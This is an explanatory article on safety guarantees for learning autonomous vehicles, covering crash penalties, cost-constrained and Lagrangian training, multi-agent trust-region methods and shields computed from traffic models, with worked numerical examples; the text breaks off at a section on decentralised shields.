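# Safety guarantees for multi-agent autonomous vehicles during learning and deployment

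## What a safety guarantee for learning vehicles claims

An autonomous vehicle's software uses measurements from cameras, radar, laser scanners or radio messages to set the steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers can write the driving rules by hand or let a computer find them by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The learned rule, called a policy, turns what a vehicle observes into a driving action. On a shared road, each vehicle's best action depends on what the others do, so researchers also use multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several policies, or one policy shared by all the vehicles, while the vehicles affect one another.

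A vehicle that learns to drive by trial and error can cause collisions while it learns. Its learned policy can also fail after training, in traffic it has not met. A safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that rules out or limits such failures during learning, after release, or both. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) proves that, while its assumptions hold, no car in a radio-linked fleet hits another or leaves its lane, whatever the learned policy proposes. How much protection this gives on a real street depends on those assumptions and on how the proof defines a collision.

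### One merging car, then two

For example, a car on a slip road has to join a motorway. Ten times a second, it observes its own speed, the remaining length of the ramp and the cars nearby, and its policy picks an acceleration and a steering angle. The reward at each step is a small amount for progress, plus more if the car completes the merge, minus a large amount if it collides. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

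At the start, the policy does not distinguish a gap that is big enough from one that is not. The car has to learn the difference by exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain, and some of those attempts end in a crash. The danger continues after exploration ends. If squeezing into a narrow gap adds 1 point for saved time and a crash subtracts 100, squeezing in raises the average score whenever it causes a crash less than about once in a hundred attempts. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction to the field, explains that penalties reduce the number of unsafe actions but do not guarantee safety, even when the policy always takes its best-known action.

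A car in the through lane may be learning as well. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, 2021) uses this setup, with automated cars in both lanes learning together among human drivers. Suppose the through-lane car has so far braked whenever another car nosed in, and the merging car has learned to push into short gaps. The through-lane car then learns to hold its speed because doing so earns more reward. The merging car observes the same gap and speeds as before, but the action that used to work now causes a collision.

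*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes this as the moving target problem. The best action for the same observed state changes over time because each learner's environment includes the other learners. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, explains that proofs that a single learner settles on a good policy assume an environment with fixed rules, and simultaneous learning breaks that assumption. Learners that ignore one another may never settle, though in practice they often do well enough. The effect can even help. In self-play, where a policy trains against copies of itself, the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, as *TerraZero* (2026) points out. For safety, though, a crash rate measured halfway through training applies only to the other drivers as they behaved at that point.

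### Who knows what, and when

The usual remedy gives the training program more information than the cars will have later. Each car has an actor, the policy that chooses its actions from its own observation. The training program adds a critic, a second network that estimates future reward from the states and actions of all the cars. Because the critic's inputs include the other cars' actions, its target no longer changes for reasons missing from those inputs. After training, the engineers discard the critic, and each car drives using only its actor. This method is called centralised training with decentralised execution. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) calls it the most common arrangement in the field and says that nobody has formally defined it.

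Central control at run time would use even more information, but it scales badly. With 7 choices of acceleration and 13 of steering, one car has 91 possible actions, two cars have 8,281 joint actions, and sixteen have about 2 × 10³¹.

In a "decentralised" system, each car chooses its own action but may still communicate with the others. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), for example, trains cars at an intersection with a central critic and separate actors, and each car receives the others' states by radio. The critic learns about the cars' joint behaviour and influences the actors during training, but it is absent when a car merges, so something else must provide protection at run time.

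### What a collision costs in each phase

A learned driving policy can pass through four phases, and the consequences of a mistake differ so much between them that a guarantee useful in one phase may be pointless in another.

In simulation, a collision only lowers a score. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a digital map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. One of their models trained on 630 years' worth of driving in under two weeks. A crash with another vehicle deducted C(1 + 0.1v) points, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a weight drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each simulated driver. At 10 m/s and full weight, the deduction is 2 points, as much as the car gains by reaching eight waypoints. If C was 0.5 or more, the crash also ended that driver's run. Drivers with a low C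 largely ignored collisions, which Sisask and colleagues wanted because it gave the other drivers more varied behaviour to learn from.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained policy, for example on a new road layout. It is needed because policies can drive much less safely on unfamiliar roads. Xu and colleagues' safest unfiltered policies collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the map where they had trained and 0.59 times on a map they had not seen (touching a lane boundary counts as a collision). Collisions can be even more frequent during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning caused 2.29 collisions per kilometre when it started from policies taken a fifth of the way through pre-training. These collisions all happened in a simulator, but they would be real if an operator fine-tuned with cars in service.

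Training on a real vehicle puts people and the vehicle at risk from the start. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, were the first to do it with deep reinforcement learning. Their reward was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took control. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a vehicle on campus roads in Tianjin for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, with a human ready to take over at any time. For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle's behaviour was close to random and the human took over often. By step 80,000, it completed the route alone. In their simulator, three standard algorithms trained without human help had between 7 and 45 collisions per 1,000 training steps, compared with about 0.6 when a human intervened, a reduction that depends on the human paying attention.

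A fixed policy does not learn as it drives, so a collision does harm without improving the policy. The natural comparison is with human drivers, for whom *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in harder surroundings such as San Francisco.

### The safe set

To prove anything about collisions one has to write down what counts as safe. Xu and colleagues describe each car by five numbers: two for position, then heading, speed and steering angle. Sixteen cars on a roundabout make a joint state x of eighty numbers. For each requirement e, such as "cars 3 and 7 stay at least 10 cm apart" or "car 3 stays at least 2 cm inside its lane", a function hₑ(x) gives the margin that remains. The safe set collects the joint states in which every margin is at least zero:

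S = { x : hₑ(x) ≥ 0 for every requirement e }

A useful guarantee has to keep the cars in the part of the safe set from which they can still avoid a collision. A car doing 50 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 16 m to stop. If it is 10 m behind a stationary lorry with no room to swerve, it is still in the safe set because every margin is positive, but a crash is already certain.

### Three strengths of guarantee

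*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes levels of safety that papers on learning vehicles often conflate. To state these levels in a simplified form, let cₖ be 1 if a collision happens at step k and 0 if not.

- A limit on expected harm requires E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_N] ≤ d: averaged over many runs, the total stays below a threshold d. Cost limits in the training objective aim at this.
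- A bound on the probability of harm requires Pr(cₖ = 0) ≥ p, with p close to 1.
- A hard guarantee requires cₖ = 0 at every step of every run.

Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 merges a day under a limit of 0.01 expected collisions per merge. A policy that crashes once in 200 merges averages 0.005, half the limit, so it complies even though it crashes fifty times a day. The first of those crashes would violate the hard guarantee. If a merge takes half a kilometre of road, the policy crashes once every 100 km, about 250 times the San Francisco rate for human drivers.

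In this example a probability bound is much like the expected-harm limit, because one merge produces at most one collision. The two differ when harm has degrees, as when it is measured by the seconds a car spends too close to another. An average of 0.02 seconds per merge could then mean one second in 2% of merges or a tenth of a second in 20%.

A probability bound can be misleading unless it is read together with the period it covers. If a vehicle has a 99.999% chance of staying safe at each step and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation during a twenty-minute drive of 12,000 steps is about 11%. Over unlimited driving that chance approaches 100%, which is why *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states probabilistic guarantees for a fixed number of steps.

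According to the 2025 survey *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, soft limits suit exploration in simulation, and hard limits suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a car collision. Hard limits require an accurate model and lead to some excess caution.

### If the assumptions hold

Every guarantee of this kind is conditional on assumptions: if they hold, a specified event does not occur. The proof establishes that conditional, but it gives no evidence that the assumptions hold on a particular street at a particular time.

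The assumptions usually fall under five heads. The table sets those of Xu and colleagues beside ways in which a road could break them.

| Assumption about | What Xu and colleagues assume | How a road could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Cars follow a simple model of steering and speed, with braking of up to 6 m/s²; the proof covers instants 0.1 s apart | Tyres on ice cannot deliver that braking; at 50 km/h a car moves 1.4 m between instants |
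| Sensing | Each car has the true states of its neighbours | A position error of half a metre is five times the 10 cm clearance |
| Communication | Radio messages arrive reliably and without delay | At 50 km/h a message 0.2 s late places the sender 2.8 m behind its true position |
| Other road users | Every vehicle cooperates and applies the same filter | Human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians do not |
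| Starting state | All cars start safe with collisions still avoidable, and any car that appears later preserves this | A van pulls out of a hidden drive 10 m ahead |

Mistakes in the vehicle model are easy to make. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the team added a limit on tyre friction. In theory, the remedy is a model broad enough to include everything the real system might do, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sets as a condition. But a broader model requires more room on the road. If the model assumes braking of 3 m/s² instead of 6 to cover wet weather, the stopping distance at 50 km/h doubles from 16 m to 32 m. The car must then refuse gaps that would be safe on a dry day.

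Authors sometimes weaken the conclusion of the conditional. No method can guarantee that a car won't be hit while stopped at a red light, so many proofs establish only what Krasowski and colleagues call legal safety, which doesn't cover collisions that other road users make inevitable. Such proofs guarantee that the car won't cause a collision, which is reasonable but weaker than guaranteeing that it won't be in one.

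The exercise is worthwhile because the table does not include the learned policy. The result of Xu and colleagues holds for any policy, however badly trained, on any map that fits the model. A poor policy makes the cars slow. Nobody has to show that a neural network will behave well on roads it has never seen, which is far harder to establish than a car's braking power.

Connected fleets and mixed traffic differ in what a guarantee can assume about communication and other road users. Connected vehicles exchange their states or plans by radio, and one designer can give them all the same rules. In mixed traffic, automated vehicles share the road with people who broadcast nothing and follow their own rules. In recorded roundabout traffic, human drivers were equally likely to enter or wait when a circulating car was 3.9 seconds away. For the policies of Xu and colleagues, the even split came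 at 1.4 seconds. No collision followed, because the policies also controlled the circulating car, which braked when it had to. A human driver already in the roundabout has the right of way and might not brake. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern about self-play in general, that policies which learn only among copies of themselves may behave unpredictably to people and fail to coordinate with them safely.

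### Three ways to change an action

Hard guarantees generally rely on a safety filter, a module that checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that fail. Krasowski and colleagues require that the check never pass an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. They classify the methods by what happens to the action.

Suppose the policy of a merging car would select an acceleration of 2 m/s², but the safety check permits only values from −6 (full braking) to +0.5. With masking, the policy can select only actions that pass the check, so 2 is unavailable. With replacement, the policy can select 2, but the filter substitutes a permitted action, such as full braking or a random action from the permitted range. With projection, the filter substitutes the nearest safe action, here +0.5. Shields, which engineers compute from a formal requirement and a model of the traffic, can use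 either masking or replacement.

The choice also affects what the policy learns. Projection changes every rejected action to one at the edge of what the filter allows, so the car practices the tightest permitted merges far more often than comfortable ones. Replacement by full braking fills the training data with emergency stops. Masking avoids both distortions, but it requires computing a large part of the permitted range before the policy acts, which can take too long for a car in dense traffic. Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average. Neither task involves traffic, so the ranking may not carry over to cars. Xu and colleagues chose projection because it keeps the corrections small.

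All three methods need at least one action that passes the check at every step, which is hard to ensure. A filter alone does not change the policy, so a policy that relies on one keeps proposing unsafe actions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* recommends using soft limits in training, so that the policy learns from fewer trials, and a hard filter at run time, to provide the safety that deployment requires.

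## Penalties and cost limits in the training objective

With a penalty of 100 points per crash, the merging car still gained by squeezing into a narrow gap whenever the risk of a crash was below about 1%. An engineer can raise the penalty to lower this risk, but Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua showed in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) that this stops working once accidents become rare.

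### The price of a rare accident

Their example is a car learning to overtake. An attempt without an accident earns a total reward, or return, between −1 and 1, depending on how well it goes. An accident happens with probability p and earns −r, so accidents lower the average return by about pr. If pr is tiny, a reckless policy that completes a few more overtakes scores higher than a careful one. For the penalty to have any influence, r must be at least on the order of 1/p. The variance of the return (its average squared distance from the mean) is then about pr², or 1/p when r = 1/p.

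If the chance p of an accident in any one attempt is one in a million, the penalty has to be about a million points. The variance of the return is then about a million, and its standard deviation is 1,000. If the learning algorithm updates the policy after every 10,000 attempts, about 99 batches in 100 contain no accident, and the penalty has no effect in those batches. In the remaining batch, a single crash lowers the average return by 100 points, while ordinary returns differ by at most 2. Measuring the average return to within 0.1 would take around 100 million attempts.

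Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that if an accident has probability p per attempt, the learner needs 1/p attempts, on average, to encounter one. They wanted p to be about one in a billion. Subtracting a baseline from each return, a standard way to reduce variance, only moves the noise into the estimate of the baseline.

The problem gets worse as training goes on. An untrained policy crashes often, so a modest penalty gives it plenty to learn from. As the policy improves, crashes become rare and the penalty has less effect, long before the crash rate approaches that of a human driver.

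Many designers therefore penalise near misses too, since these are far more common. A popular measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds. The results depend on where the designer sets the threshold. *Beyond Safety Filtering* changed only the safety term of the reward and found that learning curves varied more with the settings of penalties on distance and time to collision than with those of a term derived from a barrier function, which measures the margin to danger. If a near-miss penalty covers only the vehicles ahead and behind, the policy learns nothing from a close pass at the side.

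### Learned desires and fixed rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that the safety rules belong outside the learned part, and they split the policy in two. The learned half outputs "desires", which are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of its path. A conventional, non-learning planner turns these into a path of ten points spaced 0.1 seconds apart. Giving way, for example, means reaching the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle, and paths that miss this margin score worse. The planner also has two absolute rules: the path must stay on the road, and it must not come close to the predicted position of another vehicle at about the same time.

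The planner rejects any path that breaks these rules, however badly the learned part negotiates. But this protection depends on the accuracy of the predictions, and the path covers only one second. At 16 m/s, the speed in the team's example, a car travels 16 m in that second but needs 21 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². A permitted path can therefore end where a crash is already certain, as with the car close behind the stationary lorry. Filters that keep a stopping manoeuvre in reserve address this. The team tested the design in simulation, on a stretch of road where cars from both sides have to cross over, and described the result as a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software.

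### A limit instead of a penalty

Much of the later work keeps safety inside the learning problem but replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. Each step now has a cost cₜ, such as 1 for a collision, as well as a reward rₜ. The task, known as a constrained Markov decision process, is to find the policy π that solves:

maximise J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

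An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy with a reward of 90 and a cost of 12 to one with a reward of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first, but only the second is allowed under a cost limit of 8.

A cost limit lets the engineer specify how much harm is tolerable without guessing how large the penalty for a crash should be. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) applies this approach to merging. Its cost covers collisions, risky behaviour and unexpected decisions, and the limit on that cost depends on a risk level.

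According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the most common algorithms for such problems use a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that sets the price of one unit of cost. They look for a policy and a λ that balance the expression

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, where an episode is one run of the task, and estimate J_C.
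2. Hold λ fixed and change the policy slightly in the direction that raises L.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(J_C − d), or with 0 if that is negative. The step size η controls how fast the price moves.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per merge, λ is 50 and η is 500. A batch of 1,000 merges contains 40 collisions, so the estimated cost is 0.04 and λ rises by 500 × 0.03 to 65. Before the update, a gap that saves 1 point of time was worth taking if the crash risk was below 1 in 50. Now the risk has to be below 1 in 65. If the next batch has 5 collisions, λ drops to 62.5.

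The penalty λ rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so the method relies on violations during training. It also has the rare-accident problem, because with λ fixed, step 2 is ordinary training with a penalty of λ per collision. A limit of one collision in a million episodes would require a λ of roughly a million, and millions of episodes to estimate J_C.

### When the price keeps climbing

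Large multipliers also make training unstable. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* that the safety part of each policy update grows in proportion to the multiplier λ. In the version they analyse, λ never falls, even when the vehicle stays well within the safety limits. It rises until the violations stop, and the safety part of the updates grows with it.

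Their alternative has no multiplier. The car must follow a planned path closely without hitting anything, and it gets a budget z for its total tracking error. Training minimises the larger of two quantities, the worst safety violation still ahead and the amount by which the tracking error will exceed z. The safety limit therefore applies to the worst moment of a drive, whereas the usual formulation limits an average. On the road, the controller searches for the smallest budget at which a learned estimate still predicts safety with a small margin. That estimate can be wrong, so the method gives no hard guarantee.

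Yang and colleagues trained one car in simulation on random lane changes, overtakes and intersections, each with one parked and one moving vehicle. They compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian and DDPG-Lagrangian. During training, the unsafe fraction oscillated under both Lagrangian algorithms, though this comparison used a single random seed. The team then tested the fixed policies in six scenarios with a real electric car linked to simulated traffic. PPO-Lagrangian was unsafe in four, DDPG-Lagrangian in two and the new method in none. A hand-designed controller failed in two. In five of the six Lagrangian failures, the centre of the car ended up inside an obstacle or beyond the road edge. However, the team tested only six scenarios and assumed perfect radio communication. Only one car was learning, so the tests also don't show what happens when neighbouring cars adapt.

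Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) address the same instability differently in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*. They compute one update direction for efficient driving and another for safety, then combine the two to reduce the conflict between them. They report almost no violations in simulated multi-lane traffic.

### Small steps with a proof

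A Lagrangian method responds after the policy exceeds a cost limit. Trust-region methods estimate how an update will affect the cost before making it, and they rely on the estimate only for small changes to the policy. They measure the size of a change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the old and new policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more.

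Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extended this to several learners. In their algorithm, MACPO, all agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits. If the agents are cars, and Jᵢ is the expected cost of car i, then

Jᵢ(new) ≤ Jᵢ(old) + Lᵢ + ν(D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ), where ν = 4γA/(1 − γ)²

Lᵢ is the predicted change in cost from car i's own new policy, assuming the cars meet each situation as often as before. Dₕ is the largest KL divergence, over all possible states, between the old and new policies of car h. A is the most that one action can change car i's expected cost, compared with its average action. The last term allows for everything the prediction leaves out, including changes in the other cars' behaviour.

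The cars update their policies one at a time, in random order. Each car picks the update that most improves the shared reward while keeping the right-hand side below that car's limit, and keeps the change small enough not to push any other car over its limit. Under the theorem, the reward then never falls and every joint policy in the sequence meets every limit.

The proof requires a starting policy that already meets the limits, although the pseudocode permits one that does not. Cars that begin by acting at random will usually crash too often to meet the limits. The proof also requires exact knowledge of how each action affects reward and cost in every state, and of the maximum KL divergence over all states.

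Even so, the permitted steps are very small. With γ = 0.99 and a collision cost of 1, ν is about 39,600, so keeping the allowance below 0.001 requires the sum of all the cars' divergences to stay below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. If only one car changed its policy, and it was choosing between merging and waiting, it could raise its chance of merging from 50% to about 50.01%.

The practical version of MACPO therefore departs from the theorem. It replaces the maximum divergence with an average over sampled states, treats reward and cost as linear in the policy's parameters, and estimates the effects of actions with neural networks. If an update breaks a limit, a recovery step lowers the cost and ignores the reward. The same paper introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses multipliers instead. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MAPPO-Lagrangian as quicker to compute and easier to implement,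 but without a hard guarantee.

In 2021 Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts acted as separate agents, and costs fell to nearly zero even from unsafe starting policies. The algorithms did worse in *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), where three agents had to push a package past an obstacle. After training, MACPO avoided contact in only 9% of episodes and never delivered the package safely, while MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided contact in 33%. Neither set of tests involved driving, but together they show that the theorem does not predict how the practical algorithm will perform on a new task.

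### What an average permits

Even if the theorem held exactly during training, a limit of 0.01 expected collisions per episode would still permit 1,000 expected collisions over 100,000 episodes. That many collisions would hardly matter in a simulator, but would rule out the method for training with real cars.

Discounting can increase the number of collisions that a cost limit allows. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a collision 20 seconds into an episode counts as only 0.13 of a collision at the start. If every collision happened that late, a discounted limit of 0.01 per episode would allow about 7,500 collisions in 100,000 episodes.

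A stricter limit is hard to enforce. To expect no more than one collision in the 100,000 episodes, an operator would set d to 0.00001. A batch of 1,000 episodes then gives an estimate of zero if there are no collisions and 0.001, a hundred times the limit, if there is one. These estimates are of almost no use for adjusting the multiplier or applying the trust region.

Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Information-Based Safe And Efficient Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that limits on total cost cannot express a requirement that applies at every moment, and that in practice they rarely ensure safety during learning. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, add a short-term limit because they consider the chance of an unsafe state under a long-term limit alone unacceptable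 for driving. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) gives each state its own multiplier, so that risk can be penalised more heavily beside a lorry than on an empty road. These changes bring the objective closer to what a driver needs, but the policy still learns from samples.

### Who pays for a shared collision

If a merging car pushes in while the through-lane car holds its speed, and they collide, the training program must assign the cost to one car or both. Raising both cars' costs equally trains both to yield, so they may wait for each other. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with agents carrying a shared load towards an obstacle. One agent needs to push sideways while the others keep going, but raising every agent's cost equally produces conflicting corrections, and the group gets stuck.

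The SafeDiSTL method calculates how strongly each agent's action affected the safety margin and divides the cost in proportion. If the merging car had four times the influence of the other car, a collision cost of 1 becomes 1.6 for the merging car and 0.4 for the other, so the average stays at 1. In a simulation where city districts controlled the flow of traffic through a shared centre, SafeDiSTL resulted in 71% as many completed trips as training without a cost limit, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Congestion was similarly low with all three. However, SafeDiSTL ignores whether an action increased or reduced the safety margin, so a car that made a crash milder by braking hard could receive a large share of the cost.

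*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) instead measures how much risk a car could have avoided. For each action, a learned model predicts how the surrounding cars might respond, and the program averages the worst outcomes. It then compares the result with the risk under a safer version of the same policy. If the action taken carried a risk of 0.3 and the safer policy would have carried 0.1, the car is responsible for 0.2. A car that is about to be hit from behind and has no better option is responsible for nothing. Cars with more responsibility have to reduce their risk further in the next update. Errors in the learned model's predictions can make these responsibility values wrong.

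CARGO also sets a separate limit for each car. A shared limit can hide one car's risk. Suppose ten automated cars drive among human drivers under a shared limit of 0.01 collisions per episode. If nine never crash and the tenth crashes once in 100 episodes, the fleet meets the limit, but people in the tenth car face ten times the average risk. The tenth car would violate a separate limit of 0.001 per car.

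Teng and colleagues trained groups of automated cars to merge among simulated human drivers. In light traffic after training, the crash rate was 22.67% with MAPPO-Lagrangian, 16.67% with PCPO (a trust-region method) and 2.00% with CARGO. In dense traffic, CARGO's crash rate was 56% lower than the best alternative's. Attribution evidently helps, but 2% is still one crash in 50 runs. If each run covers half a kilometre, that is a crash every 25 km, about 1,000 times the San Francisco rate for human drivers. The study's costs combine collisions with short times to collision, so meeting the cost limit does not guarantee any particular crash rate.

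### The case for limits in training

These methods remain popular because they require little information. A basic Lagrangian algorithm needs episodes to learn from and a cost at each step, but no equations for how cars move or list of what other drivers might do. Yang and colleagues point out that safety filters usually depend on accurate models of both the cars' motion and other drivers' behavior, and can perform badly when those models are wrong. Some newer variants give up part of this advantage. SafeDiSTL requires information about how the simulated motion responds to each action, and CARGO has to learn a model of the other cars' responses. In every case, the simulator also includes assumptions about traffic, such as whether other drivers brake for a merging car.

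A limit can also cover quantities that no one would enforce at every instant, such as average delay or the number of harsh brakings per trip. For collisions, a limit is useful mainly because it reduces how often a safety filter has to intervene. At ten decisions a second, a policy that proposes an unsafe action 10% of the time triggers the filter about once a second. If training reduces that to 0.1%, the filter intervenes about once every 100 seconds, and the car spends less time braking to correct unsafe proposals. Some designers train for this directly by penalising each intervention.

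## Shields computed from a model of the traffic

A cost limit makes collisions rarer, but the policy can still choose an action that causes one. A shield blocks such actions. Engineers compute it from a model of the traffic rather than from experience, so it can protect the cars as soon as training starts.

### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

Engineers usually write the requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation that adds terms for time, such as "always", "next" and "until", to ordinary logic. If c₁ is true whenever car 1 is in a crossing, and c₂ is true whenever car 2 is, then

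□¬(c₁ ∧ c₂)

means that at every step (□) it is not the case (¬) that both cars are in the crossing. The notation also covers rules that depend on the past, such as "the car that arrives second stays out until the first has left". A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine whose state records what the rule depends on, here which car arrived first.

Next the engineers build the traffic model by dividing the road into cells and the speeds into levels, then listing the states each action can lead to. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the model can omit details irrelevant to safety, such as a vehicle's destination. For an absolute guarantee, the model also omits probabilities and treats anything the other road users might do, however unlikely, as a move an opponent can choose. This makes the model a two-player game, which the cars lose if they ever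 reach a collision state.

A program solves the game backwards. It first marks the collision states. It then marks every state in which the opponent can respond to any action by the cars with a move to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. In every unmarked state, the cars have at least one action that keeps them in unmarked states whatever the opponent does. The shield permits exactly these actions.

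For example, suppose a car approaching a lorry moves 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step, and before each move its policy can lower that speed by one, hold it or raise it by one. The lorry may creep forward, but the calculation has to allow for it standing still. In that case, the car hits the lorry if it moves d cells or more, where d is the distance between them.

1. The first pass marks the states in which the car hits the lorry immediately even if it brakes. These are speed 3 with d at most 2, and speed 2 with d = 1.
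2. The second pass adds speed 3 with d = 3, because braking leads to speed 2 with d = 1, which already has a mark.
3. The third pass finds nothing new.

At speed 3 with d = 4, the shield therefore permits only braking. The car can hold speed 3 only if d is at least 7. A filter that checked only one step ahead would let the car hold speed 3 at d = 6, which would leave it three cells short of the lorry and unable to stop in time.

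### Before or after the policy chooses

A pre-shield masks unsafe actions before the policy chooses one, and a post-shield replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. Pre-shields suit learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, while post-shields can be attached to almost any algorithm.

With several cars the timing matters more, because whether car 1 can go may depend on what car 2 is about to do. A post-shield can check the cars' proposed actions together, but each car must send its proposal and wait for the answer before moving. A pre-shield that gives each car its own list of allowed actions avoids this exchange, but every combination of actions from those lists has to be safe.

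### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two cars stand one cell from a crossing, on different roads, and each can go or wait.

| | Car 2 waits | Car 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 waits** | safe | safe |
| **Car 1 goes** | safe | collision |

A central shield, which checks the joint action, forbids only "both go". If both cars propose to go, it makes one of them wait.

If each car has its own independent list, no pair of lists can keep both one-car outcomes and exclude the crash. To keep the outcome in which only car 1 goes, car 1's list must include "go" and car 2's must include "wait". To keep the outcome in which only car 2 goes, car 1's list must include "wait" and car 2's must include "go". Both lists then include "go", so both cars can go at once and collide.

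The engineers can make both cars wait, or they can introduce a priority rule. If car 1 has priority, it may go or wait, and car 2 must wait while car 1 is there. This rule prevents car 2 from going while car 1 waits, which would also be safe and might sometimes be better, for instance when a queue has formed behind car 2. It also leaves both cars standing at the crossing if car 1's policy never chooses to go. The formula permits this because it forbids collisions but does not require either car to cross.

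### Shields that check several cars together

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduced shields for groups of learners. Its central shield replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. The team tested it on four grid maps, where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. After training without a shield, the better of two learning algorithms averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions, depending on the map. With the shield, there were no collisions, and the reward was higher on three of the four maps. When the team raised the collision penalty for the weaker algorithm instead of using a shield, its agents stopped heading for their targets on two maps.

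Each shield took less than two minutes to compute on an ordinary computer, but the team could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps.

Their alternative, the factored shield, divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own shield, which checks only the agents inside. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it; otherwise it stays where it is. Collisions remained at zero, but rewards were lower than with the central shield on all four maps, including one where the reward was 38 instead of 74. But the factored shield made larger groups possible. In two navigation tasks with four agents, there were about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 training episodes without a shield, and none with one.

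An agent on a grid can safely stay where it is by default, but a car at 50 km/h needs 16 m to stop. A shield for roads would therefore have to decide whether a car may cross from one block into another at least 16 m before the border. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, also object that factored shields save little computation unless very few agents interact. At a busy junction, most of the cars could be in the same block.

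Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach within k steps. The shields of nearby agents merge into one that uses all their states, then split again when the agents separate. On grids with four agents, these dynamic shields prevented all collisions, and the agents earned more reward than with factored shields. Dynamic shields also prevented all collisions among up to twelve agents with momentum. In one task with twelve agents, agents with dynamic shields earned an average reward of −129, while agents trained with a safety penalty earned −141 and still had 38 collisions on average.

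The weakness of this shield is that it checks only k steps ahead. At ten decisions a second, a shield with k = 5 checks the next half second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 7 m. It would therefore treat the car as safe 10 m behind a stationary lorry, although a crash is already certain. Brorholt and colleagues make the general objection that such a lookahead does not guarantee safety beyond its horizon. The proof by Xiao and colleagues relies on recomputing the shield before the k steps run out, but recomputing helps only if a safe action still exists at that point. For this car, k would have to be at least 24 to cover a full stop.

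The zero-collision results also depended on a known model of the agents' motion. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the motion and removed the agents' braking action. With eight agents, the per-step safety rate stayed above 90%, which would allow a collision in nearly one step in ten.

### Shields that need no messages on the road

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to split a central shield into one shield per agent. For each state, the algorithm starts with a single safe joint action and tries to add more actions, one agent at a time. It accepts an addition only if every resulting joint action is safe.

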